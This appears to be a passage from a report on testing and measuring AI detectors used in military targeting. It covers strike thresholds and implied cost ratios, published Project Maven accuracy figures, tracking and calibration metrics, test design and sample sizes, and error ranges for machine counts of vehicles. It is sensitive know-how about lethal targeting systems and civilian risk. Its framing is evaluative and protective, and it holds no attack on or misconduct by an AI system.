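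The duty to verify requires a planner to check a machine detection again if that is feasible, even when the detection has already met the threshold for a strike. But lawyers disagree about what is feasible. According to the ICRC, it may depend partly on how important and urgent it is to destroy the target. It also depends on how many people are available to check, so a force that removes its reviewers makes verification harder and could then claim that little was feasible. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, write that some of the staff Hegseth cut might be restored, and RecentlyHeard reports that up to half of the lost posts could return.

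The presumption in cases of doubt is also of little use if the person deciding does not know about the doubt. Schools are one of the treaty's examples, but the planners of the Minab strike had no reason to apply the presumption because their database listed the school as a military site.

### The objection to pricing lives

Many people will object to the cost rule itself because they think a civilian's life should not be weighed against a destroyed launcher. The people who would be killed by mistake also have no say in the ratio and usually gain nothing from the attack. The ratio of 50 to 1 looks precise, but somebody simply chose it.

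The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anyone writes it down. Rearranging the rule for a bar t gives:

C_FP / C_miss = t / (1 − t)

| Bar for a strike | Implied cost of a wrongful attack, in lost opportunities | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 that just clear the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 500 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 300 |
| 90% | 9 | 100 |
| 98% | 49 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1 |

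A force that attacks when it is at least 90% sure of a target accepts up to one wrongful attack in ten. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities and operators fire at anything above a default threshold of 0.7, they are treating a wrongful attack as little more than twice as bad as a lost opportunity, a ratio few commanders would defend in public.

The reply works against anyone who wants to attack on uncertain evidence without weighing the two errors, but not against someone who thinks forces should never attack on such evidence. Refusing is a consistent position, and for some uses the right one. The reply also does not show that any particular ratio is acceptable. The formula is more useful for revealing a ratio already in use than for justifying a new one, and the legal limits apply whatever the ratio is.

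Writing down the tolerance also lets investigators tell a mistake from an accepted risk. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story suggests that the targeting at Minab may have worked as intended, and that the United States may have been willing to risk many civilian deaths to hit an important target, but also that the intelligence may have been out of date. Later accounts from officials support the second explanation. If commanders had recorded beforehand how much risk they would accept at that site, investigators could check which explanation is right. The reviewer also argues that designers and users choose the settings on AI-supported weapons, so both may have to answer for them.

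### Writing the tolerance down

A usable tolerance includes the use, the object, the conditions, the maximum rate for each type of error, and the fallback. The table shows two examples with invented limits.

| | Cueing an analyst | Checking for civilians before a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Choose which vehicles an analyst examines | Support a finding that nobody is near the target |
| Object | Trucks and rocket launchers | People in the open, up to ten |
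| Conditions | Desert, daylight, clear air, named camera, maximum height and software version | The same, plus an unobstructed view of the whole danger area |
| Maximum missed detections | 10% of vehicles present | 0.1% of people present |
| Maximum false positives | 100 an hour for each analyst | One in five empty scenes |
| Fallback | Analysts search the video themselves | Delay the strike and use other sources |

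A description of the use has to include who or what acts on the output. If a person decides whether to fire, the software can display weak detections without harm. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. In such systems, the threshold for displaying a detection would become the threshold for acting on it, and a value that suits cueing would be far too low. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

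The limits in the civilian column come from accepting a 1% chance of missing at least one of ten people present. If misses are independent, the detector must find each person 99.9% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰ is about 0.99. A detector therefore cannot be used for this purpose unless its makers can prove in testing that it meets the limit.

A fallback needs a trigger that the crew can recognise, such as fog, a new software version or a restart. Manson told Hendrix about an American team in Afghanistan in 2001 that was using a device to call in a strike when the battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. A rule that someone must re-enter and confirm the coordinates after every loss of power could have prevented it.

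## Testing a system before it is used

A limit such as "no more than 10% of vehicles missed" is useful only if someone can test whether a system meets it. Buyers often start with accuracy figures from the press instead. Two figures recur in accounts of Maven, one of about 80% from soon after its first deployment in 2017, and one of about 60% from a comparison in which analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps scored 84%.

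### Where the published figures come from

The 80% figure comes from a trial in December 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes computers processing video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the computers correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week and six software updates, they did so around 80% of the time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits the news site Defense One, repeats only the 80% figure.

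The rise shows how quickly the team could adapt the software to one place. It is weaker evidence of how well the software would work elsewhere. Nothing in the article shows whether the team measured accuracy on video it had not used for the updates. Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the location differed from the archived video used in training. The location might, for example, have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals.

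But Manson later reported that more than half of the detections were wrong in Somalia, where she places the first deployment that same month. Both accounts could be true, even of the same software. If a detector correctly names 80 of 100 real objects but also draws boxes around 100 rocks and bushes, a tester could report an accuracy of 80%, even though only 80 of its 180 boxes, or 44%, would be right.

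Military Times attributes the comparison with analysts to a 2024 Bloomberg report, apparently Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Later accounts include different details from that report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a short summary, says that Maven identified "objects" about 60% of the time in tests. A syndicated article on Nordot says that soldiers using various types of imagery could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. If that version is right, the 60% figure applies to tanks and is weak evidence of how well Maven identifies people, trucks or ships. The "adverse conditions" in Military Times may also have been snow alone.

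No newer comparison with numbers seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page, lists improving models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives Maven has helped with. It gives no figures and does not make clear whether the models have reached that level. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) refers to models that outperform people but also gives no figures. Pierson used to be the agency's director for analysis, so she may have seen results that outsiders have not.

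The machine scored 24 points below humans in the one published comparison, although a Maven team member told Manson, in a conversation about friendly fire that Kraus recounts, that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The comparison is at least two years old, and today's models may do much better. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is one manufacturer's estimate for a different product.

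### What a bare percentage omits

The 60% could be recall, precision, or the share of tanks that the software named correctly in pictures of single vehicles. The figure also depends on the threshold. The detector in the car park example finds 60% of the trucks at a threshold of 0.9 and 95% at 0.3, so a supplier could quote either figure for the same software.

People also have a threshold for reporting, so an analyst told to report only tanks they are sure of will find fewer than one who may also report possible tanks. The gap between 84% and 60% is therefore a fair measure of skill only if the soldiers and the software produced about the same number of false positives, and none of the accounts gives those numbers.

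None of them gives the number of tanks either. The percentages would fit a test in which the software got 15 of 25 tanks right and the soldiers got 21 of 25. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one such test in nine. If each had seen 250 tanks and scored the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The object labels used in a test also need to be as specific as the task requires. Pierson points out that an analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made tanks that look alike. A good score for detecting tanks is not evidence that a system can distinguish between these models.

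An accuracy figure is therefore usable only if it is reported with the object, the conditions, the threshold, the type of error and the number of cases. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard model card, a summary sheet for each model. A card like this would be a natural place for these details.

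### Measures of detection and counting

To calculate average precision, testers lower the threshold step by step, multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that step, and add up the results. The four thresholds in the car park table give a rough value:

average precision ≈ 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.68 ≈ 0.89

Buyers can use this to compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. But an operator works at one threshold and cannot tell from the 0.89 how many false positives and misses to expect there.

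Suppliers often average the scores for each class and quote the result as mean average precision, or mAP. If a detector scores 0.9 for cars, 0.9 for trucks and 0.3 for rocket launchers, its mAP is 0.7. A buyer who sees only that figure can't tell that the detector is poor at finding launchers.

mAP can also understate performance on small objects because it depends on overlap, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Machine Learning Performance System Design for Defense Applications*. Take a person who covers three pixels by three. If the detector's box is two pixels too far to the left, its overlap with the true box is 0.2. At the usual limit of 0.5, the test records a missed person and a false positive, although an analyst would say the software had found the person. The same two-pixel error on a truck 30 pixels long and 12 wide leaves an overlap of 0.88. The article adds that mAP scores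 each frame separately, so it leaves out any improvement from combining several frames.

Mean absolute count error is a more direct measure of error in the counts that an intelligence report contains. Testers find how far the machine count is above or below the true count in each image and average these differences, ignoring their signs. The average does not show missed objects and false detections that cancel out within an image, as they do for the car park detector at a threshold of 0.6.

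Mean absolute count error ignores whether each count is too high or too low, so it also hides whether errors add up or cancel out when counts are combined. Suppose one detector counts two trucks too few at each of ten depots, and another counts two too many at five depots and two too few at the other five. Both have a mean absolute count error of two, but across all ten depots the first detector's total is 20 trucks short and the second's is correct. Testers can show this difference by also reporting the average error with its sign, which is −2 for the first detector and 0 for the second.

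### Ten vehicles reported as fifty

Tracking needs measures of its own. The oldest in common use is MOTA, short for multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / true objects, summed over all frames

Consider a video of 1,000 frames, about 33 seconds, with ten vehicles in view throughout. There are 10,000 true vehicle positions to find. The system misses 500 of them, reports 200 false positives and makes 40 identity switches:

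MOTA = 1 − (500 + 200 + 40) / 10,000 = 92.6%

If every switch starts a new label, the ten vehicles produce 10 + 40 = 50 tracks, and a system that counts tracks reports 50 vehicles. False positives that last long enough to form tracks would raise the count further. If the switches only exchange labels between vehicles already in view, the system still reports ten. MOTA is 92.6% in both cases.

MOTA is so high because it counts an identity switch as one error, in the frame where it happens, and does not count the wrong label in later frames. Removing all 40 switches would raise the score only to 93%. MOTA also does not show how the misses are distributed, so the 500 misses could be brief gaps in all ten tracks or one vehicle lost for half the video.

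IDF1, the identification F1 score, puts more weight on keeping the same label. It pairs each real vehicle with at most one track for the whole video and counts only the positions where the two match:

IDF1 = 2 × matched positions / (true positions + reported positions)

The system reported 9,500 correct positions and 200 false ones, or 9,700 in all. If the misses and switches are shared equally among the ten vehicles, each vehicle has 950 correct positions, which four switches split into five tracks of 190. Only one of the five tracks can count as the vehicle's match, so the ten vehicles have 1,900 matched positions in total, and IDF1 is 3,800 / 19,700, or 19%.

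But IDF1 does not measure how many different labels the tracker uses in the rest of a track. If a vehicle keeps one label for half the video, it adds the same amount to the score whether the tracker gives it one other label or 40 in the other half.

HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, calculates separate scores for detection and for association, which is how consistently labels stay with their objects. The detection score is the number of correct detections divided by correct detections, misses and false positives together. In this example, the association score for a correct detection is the share of the vehicle's 1,000 positions that carry the same label, and HOTA averages that over all correct detections:

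detection = 9,500 / (9,500 + 500 + 200) = 0.93

association = 190 / 1,000 = 0.19

HOTA = √(0.93 × 0.19) ≈ 42%

The full HOTA measure repeats the calculation at overlap limits from 0.05 to 0.95 and averages the results. A single HOTA score does not show which of its two parts is weak. A tracker that never changed a label but reported 41 false vehicles in every frame would also score 42%, so testers should publish the two parts separately.

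IDF1 and HOTA depend heavily on when the switches occur. In the right-hand column below, each vehicle keeps its first label for 900 correct positions, and all its switches come in the last 50.

| | Switches spread evenly | Switches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| IDF1 | 19% | 91% |
| HOTA, at one overlap limit | 42% | 89% |
| Vehicles reported | 50 | 50 |
| Vehicles present | 10 | 10 |

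An analyst following one vehicle would be far better off with the tracker on the right, and IDF1 and HOTA reflect that. But the two trackers are equally bad for someone who needs to know how many vehicles there are. A test of counting therefore has to compare the reported total directly with the true total.

### Confidence scores and the missile test

A test must also cover the model's confidence scores, because anyone who uses a cost rule to decide when to act needs the real chance that a detection is correct. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so about 80% of detections with scores near 0.8 should be correct. To check this, testers group detections by score and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct.

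Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error, the average gap between a group's confidence score and the share of its detections that are right, weighted by the number of detections in each group. Suppose 400 detections score about 0.9 and 360 are right, which leaves no gap. Another 100 score about 0.6 but only 30 are right, a gap of 30 points. The expected calibration error is (400 × 0 + 100 × 30) / 500, or six points, which looks small even though the scores are about 30 points too high for a fifth of the detections.

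Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in each place. If detections with a score of 0.8 are right 95% of the time in desert and 65% in jungle, and half come from each, the average is 80%, which matches the score even though the score is too low for desert and too high for jungle. Calibration also doesn't account for objects the detector misses entirely, because they have no score.

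The experimental Air Force targeting model described earlier is an extreme case of poor calibration. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* details the account given by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story on 13 December.

Simpson said the model performed well in the first part of the test, when a sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. A different sensor then viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The model was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", he said, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90% was therefore the model's own confidence, although the headline could lead a reader to think that testers had measured a 90% success rate that then fell sharply. Defense One gives no measured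 accuracy for the first sensor.

Military Times later wrote that the model scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with a second sensor and does not mention operational use. Defense One also does not say how many images the test used, so the 25% is one officer's rough figure.

Simpson blamed the training data for the failure. Readers can't tell from his account which change mattered most, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Recalibrating the model's confidence scores probably would not have been enough. Developers do this by replacing each score with the share of detections at that score that were correct in a test. If they had used test images from the first sensor, where the model worked well, it could still have been far too confident with the second.

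### Designing the test

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing by the Pentagon's AI office, then called CDAO, divides testing into four levels. Testers examine the model by itself, then the model inside the wider system, then how well the system helps people make decisions, and finally how it performs on representative missions against realistic adversaries. A detector can do well at the first level and fail at the second if, for example, the real video link delivers more heavily compressed images than those used in the first test.

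The Department of Defense has added guidance for different stages of testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which covers realistic use. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and the Department of Defense (2025) issued a similar guidebook for autonomous systems that September. A detector and tracker can be tested in the order below.

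Before training starts, testers should set aside every image from certain places and from at least one season. A test of Maven confined to summer would not have revealed the drop to 30% in snow. Splitting the frames at random is much easier but nearly useless for video, because a test frame may have been taken a thirtieth of a second after a training frame. The detector can then score well by recognising trucks and backgrounds it has already seen. Results from held-out places are a better guide to the next deployment, and the result from the worst place deserves as much attention as the average.

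Pierson writes that models for targeting need validation across sensors, conditions and time, so testers should hold out one sensor's data from training as well if the force may change cameras. They should also run tests that change one thing at a time, such as the viewing angle, while keeping the sensor and vehicles the same. Such tests would have made Simpson's result much more informative.

Developers must not see the held-out images, or they will adjust the model to them. Even without such adjustment, choosing the best of many versions inflates the measured accuracy. If 20 versions are all 80% accurate and each is tested on a different set of 100 scenes, the highest scorer will typically get about 87%. On a fresh set of scenes, that version would score about 80%.

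**A test set should include rare and civilian scenes.** Ordinary video may contain very few of the scenes where an error would do most harm, so testers have to look for them. Examples include schools, markets, ambulances, crowded buses and lorries with loads that resemble weapons. Testers also need scenes without any military object to measure false positives. Pierson says such negative examples often matter as much as correct detections when developers prepare training data.

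The results for these scenes should stay separate from the rest. If a detector gets 95% of 950 ordinary scenes right but only 40% of 50 market scenes, its overall score is still 92%, which barely reflects the poor results on market scenes.

**Two people should label the test images independently, and testers should measure how much they disagree.** The labellers should not see the machine's output either. If they start from its boxes, they may leave its mistakes in place, and the test will then count those mistakes as correct.

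Simple agreement can be misleading for rare objects. Say two labellers each mark 50 rocket launchers among 1,000 vehicles, but only 30 of the launchers are the same. They agree on 96% of the vehicles, mostly because both recognise ordinary trucks. Of the 70 vehicles that either of them called a launcher, they agree on fewer than half. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

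kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two labellers agree on 96% of vehicles, but each calls 5% of vehicles launchers, so they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody could use labels this inconsistent to verify that a detector finds 98% of launchers.

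A third expert can settle many of the disagreements between labellers. That doesn't help when all the labellers make the same mistake, as they may if a bus and a box truck look identical from above. Testers can check for shared mistakes by parking known vehicles at recorded positions and filming them.

**A test should compare the analyst alone, the machine alone and both together.** In a study of how the Air Force should test AI, the US National Academies write that users will judge a new capability against the system's performance before it had AI. A test of image-analysis software therefore has to include analysts working without it. It also has to include analysts working with the software, because separate scores for the analyst and the machine do not show how the two will perform as a team.

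The Maven figures illustrate this if both are treated as recall. The analysts miss 16% of tanks and the software misses 40%. If they search separately and their misses are independent, both miss 0.16 × 0.40, or 6.4%, of the tanks, and together they find about 94%. If the analysts instead look only at what the software highlights and recognise 84% of the tanks there, the team finds 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50%. Adding the software could therefore raise the analysts' 84% or cut it sharply, depending on how they use it.

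Testers assign video clips to the three arrangements at random, since one might otherwise get easier clips. They allow the same time for each arrangement and never show an analyst the same clip twice, since the analyst might remember the answers. They should record false positives and time as well as recall, because a team that finds more tanks may also report more that do not exist.

The last step is a trial in realistic use. The 18th Airborne Corps used its Scarlet Dragon exercises as operational tests, which Probasco describes as part of a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production. General Michael Kurilla, then the corps commander, judged progress by how efficient targeting had become. This measure can show whether the software helps soldiers work faster, but a fast targeting cell can still choose wrong targets. One item on a CDAO checklist is whether the chosen metrics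 suit both the task and the operational context. For targeting, those metrics would have to include errors as well as speed.

Systems that are updated often also need to be tested often. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, has recommended that Pentagon policy require iterative testing and continuing input from users. If a detector changes every 90 days, testers need to rerun the held-out set on each version, because an update that improves detection in snow may worsen it in desert. They also need to add new images to the set regularly. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed data can become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment, and a fixed test set will become outdated for the same reason.

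### How many scenes are enough

A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is p and the scenes are independent, the chance of no errors in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 scenes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a perfect result in 300 scenes shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. For a test of n scenes with no errors, this upper limit is about 3 / n.

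| Independent scenes | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Testing requires scenes with launchers, to measure how many the system misses, and scenes without them, to measure false positives. In a region where 20 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile, a random sample of 300 vehicles would probably contain at most one hostile vehicle. That would be enough to measure false positives but not recall, the share of hostile vehicles the system detects.

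Video makes it easy to overestimate the sample. A five-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 9,000 frames, and treating them as independent would turn a perfect result into an upper limit of 0.03%. But the frames show the same trucks in the same light from nearly the same angle. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each clip, and r measures how alike the results are within a clip, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. For a single clip of 9,000 frames, the effective size is 2 when r is 0.5 and 1.1 when r is 0.9. A perfect result in one independent scene rules out only error rates above 95%, so it is almost no evidence of reliability. A few frames from each of 300 clips would provide far stronger evidence than every frame of one clip.

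The same correction applies to places. If testers film 30 scenes at each of ten depots and r is 0.2 within a depot, the 300 scenes provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. If the system makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is then nearly 7% instead of 1%. Visiting more depots is usually better than filming more scenes at each one.

Strict error limits require very large tests. If a system that checks for civilians before a strike may miss at most 0.1% of people, it would have to be tested on about 3,000 independent people without missing any. If it missed one, the test would need about 4,700. In the strike example where the system may wrongly flag only one harmless vehicle in 28,000, the test would need about 84,000 harmless vehicles with no false flags. Few forces could collect that much independent video for one type of terrain, so for these uses a test is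 more likely to rule a system out than to show that it is good enough.

The 10% limit on missed vehicles in cueing is much easier to check. A detector that finds 29 independent vehicles without a miss would be shown to meet it. However, a good detector that misses 5% of vehicles would pass this test only 23% of the time. Testers can reject such a detector less often by using 200 vehicles and allowing up to 12 misses. It would then pass about 80% of the time, while a detector that misses 10% would pass less than 5% of the time.

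## Putting an error range on a machine count

A test on hundreds of scenes measures a detector's performance across many places, but an analyst who receives a count of 84 vehicles from one depot needs to know how far the true number could be from 84. *Quality Assurance for Unattended Computer Vision Counting* (Starr and Mulia, 2022) describes a method for working this out. It is a patent application that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency filed in November 2021, and both inventors were government employees.

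People first label a few images of the site and record the true count, the missed detections and the false positives in each. After that, the method needs only the machine count, so it works over a radio link too weak to carry images and with any vision tool, including one whose supplier keeps its workings secret.

### Correcting the count

The machine count leaves out the missed objects and includes the false positives, so:

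true count = machine count − false positives + missed detections

The number of misses changes with the number of vehicles present. Starr and Mulia therefore use the miss rate, the share of vehicles present that the detector misses (1 minus recall), which should be steadier. Replacing the missed detections with miss rate × true count and solving for the true count gives:

true count = (machine count − false positives) / (1 − miss rate)

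Suppose that, on labelled images of the depot, the detector misses an average of 20% of the vehicles and reports four false positives per image. A machine count of 84 then gives an estimate of (84 − 4) / 0.8 = 100 vehicles, of which the detector found 80 and missed 20.

To put a range on this figure, the method rewrites the correction as a straight line:

true count − machine count = slope × machine count + intercept

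slope = miss rate / (1 − miss rate)

intercept = −false positives / (1 − miss rate)

In the example, the slope is 0.25 and the intercept is −5, so the correction is 0.25 × 84 − 5 = 16, and the corrected count is again 84 + 16 = 100.

Anyone programming the method from the published application should rederive these equations, because the text contains sign errors. One equation has a minus sign where an equals sign belongs. Another subtracts the intercept, although the intercept is already negative. In the example, that would add 5 instead of subtracting it and give 110 vehicles.

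Each labelled image has its own slope and intercept. The method averages these values with a filter that gives the newest image a weight of 0.17 and the previous average a weight of 0.83. Newer images therefore get more weight than older ones, which suits a detector that its developers keep improving.

### From a correction to a range

The slope and intercept vary from image to image, and this variation determines the width of the range. If the two vary independently, their variances add up:

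standard deviation of the correction = √((standard deviation of slope × machine count)² + (standard deviation of intercept)²)

Standard deviations of 0.05 for the slope and 2 for the intercept combine to give √(4.2² + 2²), or about 4.7 vehicles. When the slope varies by 0.05, the miss rate varies by only about three percentage points, so the example describes a very steady site.

If the errors followed a normal distribution and the standard deviation were known exactly, 90% of them would lie within 1.645 standard deviations. A standard deviation estimated from a few images may be too small, so the method replaces 1.645 with a larger factor from the t-distribution. For 20 images the factor is 1.73. The average correction is also uncertain, which widens the range by another factor of √(1 + 1/20):

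range = 1.73 × 4.65 × √(1 + 1/20) ≈ 8

The reported count is therefore 100 plus or minus 8, or 92 to 108 vehicles. Under the method's assumptions, about 90% of such ranges contain the true count. Starr and Mulia also multiply the range by 0.95 and adjust the slope terms, mainly to correct for errors that aren't quite normally distributed. The example leaves out these small adjustments.

| Labelled images | t factor | Range around 100 |
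|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.31 | ± 36 |
| 5 | 2.13 | ± 11 |
| 20 | 1.73 | ± 8 |
| 100 | 1.66 | ± 8 |

Labelling more than 20 images hardly narrows the range, because most of its width comes from real variation between images. But the filter gives old images little weight, so 20 labelled images give about as much information about the average correction as 11 equally weighted ones. Accounting for this would make the range closer to 9 than 8.

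Small counts are much less certain in relative terms. With the same coefficients, a machine count of 8 gives an estimate of 5 plus or minus 4, which is little help to an analyst trying to determine whether a site has two rocket launchers or eight.

### When snow falls

The method requires the miss rate and the number of false positives to each stay roughly constant over 8 to 22 consecutive images, and the detector's F1 score to be at least 0.6 on the labelled images.

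Suppose snow raises the miss rate at the depot from 0.2 to 0.5 while the same 100 vehicles stay parked. The detector finds 50 of them and adds four false positives, so the machine count is 54. The method still uses the slope and intercept from clear weather:

corrected count = 54 + 0.25 × 54 − 5 ≈ 62

The new range is plus or minus 6, and the true count lies more than 30 vehicles outside it. The range is narrower than before because it shrinks as the machine count falls, so a detector that misses more vehicles produces a report that looks more precise.

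The application includes a status signal meant to warn of unstable conditions. It compares the standard deviation of the slope with its average, does the same for the false positives, and warns if either ratio exceeds about four. The method updates both ratios only when someone supplies new labelled images, so the signal will not warn of a change such as snowfall unless someone labels images taken after it.

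The signal would probably not appear even if someone did. The slope's ratio is 0.2 in clear weather and, by the method's formulas, would stay below 1 as labelled images of the snow came in. For the ratio to reach 4, the slope's standard deviation would have to rise from 0.05 to 1. The range around a count of 100 would then be about plus or minus 149, which is wide enough to show that something was wrong without the signal.

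New labels fix the count, but slowly. The method would give a count of about 69 vehicles after one labelled image of the snow, about 85 after five and about 94 after ten. Regular relabelling limits how long a wrong correction can last.

In heavier snow, even relabelling can fail. At a miss rate of 0.6, the machine count is 44 and the F1 score falls to 0.56. The method discards labelled images with an F1 score below 0.6 because they make its coefficients unstable. It would therefore discard the evidence that its correction was wrong, and its estimate would stay at 50 vehicles, plus or minus 5.

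Starr and Mulia also suggest optional alerts, including one for a wide range and one for a large gap between the machine count and the corrected count, but both the range and the gap shrink in the snow. An alert for a sudden change between two successive reports would work better. It would also go off when vehicles really left, so someone would have to check the image to find out whether they had.

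A change in the number of vehicles can also make the estimate wrong. Early in development, the inventors fitted a curve in which missed detections equalled 0.09 × (true count)^1.3. On that curve, a detector misses 18% of ten vehicles but 36% of 100. They dropped it because a constant miss rate was simpler and performed about as well in their tests. But if the curve were right for a depot and all the labelled images showed about ten vehicles, the method would report only 78 when 100 arrived, even with no false positives, and so understate the kind of build-up the analyst would be watching for.

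### A method without a public record

Starr and Mulia refer to extensive testing, with miss rates from 0.14 to 0.35 and machine counts from 1 to 190 for some of the adjustments. The application doesn't report how often the true count fell within the 90% range, which is the result a user would most want to see. The miss rate in the snow example is also outside the range tested.

A US patent examiner rejected all 20 claims for the method in October 2024, according to *Quality Assurance for Unattended Computer Vision Counting*, a Prosecution Insights page that tracks the application. The examiner's reason was that the claims describe mathematical calculations, which US law treats as an abstract idea. The agency replied in March 2026, and the page showed no grant by the end of May. The rejection concerns what can be patented and is not evidence that the method fails.

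A second application, from December 2022, has a broader status signal. Prosecution Insights lists six measures for the signal, including the detector's average F1 score and the number of labelled images. In the snow example, the F1 score would fall from 0.87 to 0.65, so setting a suitable minimum score could catch the problem. Again, this would work only after someone had labelled a snowy image.

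There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has used the method in operations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has had many detectors to try it on through its work on Maven, and it may use the method or a successor without saying so.

### Has the number of vehicles changed?

Suppose the depot's corrected count is 100 on Monday and 112 on Friday, each plus or minus 8. The ranges overlap between 104 and 108, which may suggest that nothing has changed. But both errors would have to be fairly large, and in opposite directions, for the true numbers to be equal. If the errors are independent, the range of the difference is:

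√(8² + 8²) ≈ 11

The rise is therefore 12 plus or minus about 11, a range that just excludes zero. An analyst could report a probable increase but couldn't say whether two vehicles had arrived or 20.

Errors on two days at the same depot are rarely fully independent. Both counts use the same average slope and intercept, and errors in these largely cancel when one count is subtracted from the other, so a range of plus or minus 11 is slightly too wide. Different weather on the two days makes the range too narrow. If Monday is clear, it snows on Friday and no vehicle moves, the reports are 100 plus or minus 8 and 62 plus or minus 6. Subtracting them gives a false departure of 38 vehicles, plus or minus 10.

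Watching many sites also produces false alarms. If 50 depots don't change, a 90% range will still exclude zero at about five of them in each round of comparisons. A 99% range would reduce this to about one every two rounds. It would also widen the range for the difference at this depot to about plus or minus 19, so the range around the rise of 12 would include zero.

### Conformal prediction

The agency's method assumes that errors are roughly normally distributed. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by setting the range directly from observed errors. An analyst labels 20 images that were not used to fit the correction, records how far off the corrected count was in each, and sorts the errors by size. For a 90% range, the analyst takes the 19th smallest error. If that error is 9 vehicles, the analyst reports the next count as plus or minus 9.

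The 19th comes from multiplying 20 + 1 by 0.9 and rounding up. Taking the 18th, which is 90% of 20, would make the range slightly too narrow. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes this adjustment for the size of the labelled set. With fewer than nine images, the calculation gives no finite 90% range. The agency's formula assumes a distribution, so it can give one from as few as two images.

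The guarantee holds on average over many sets of labelled images, but it may not hold for a particular set. With sets of 20 independent images, about one in 14 gives ranges that contain the true count less than 80% of the time.

The new image must also be exchangeable with the labelled ones, a condition that *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) describes as weaker than independence. In practice, the new image must be no more likely than any of the other 20 to have the largest error. A snowy image after 20 clear ones fails this condition, so conformal prediction would not have given a reliable error range for the depot count.

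Published work on detectors mostly applies conformal prediction to things other than counts. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts ranges on the edges of boxes and gives sets of possible classes. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) produces several candidate outlines for an object. Its vehicle example aims for 90% of these sets to contain an outline whose overlap with the true one exceeds 0.842. A guarantee about an outline or a class helps with identification and aiming, but it doesn't bound the number of vehicles the detector missed.

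Conformal risk control can do that, because it adjusts the detector's threshold. The user sets a limit on the average share of objects missed per image, then chooses the highest threshold that satisfies:

(n × average share missed in the labelled images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of labelled images. With 20 images and a limit of 20%, the detector's miss rate on those images can be at most 16%. A limit of 0.1%, like the earlier one for civilians near a target, would need 999 labelled images with no misses.

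Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested this with a standard detector on road scenes, setting a 20% limit on missed objects. They first used images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each condition kept misses at about 19% in all four, with 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image.

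The limit was harder to meet at night. In a second collection, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting it on night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image, which would make the display almost unusable for an analyst. Between 11% and 18% of objects received no box at any usable threshold, so no usable threshold could have met a 10% limit.

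These images came from cars and roadsides, but the lesson about calibration probably applies to drone images too. A depot needs separate labelled images for snow, and the software needs a way to determine when it is snowing. When Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera alone, they could not reliably identify fog.

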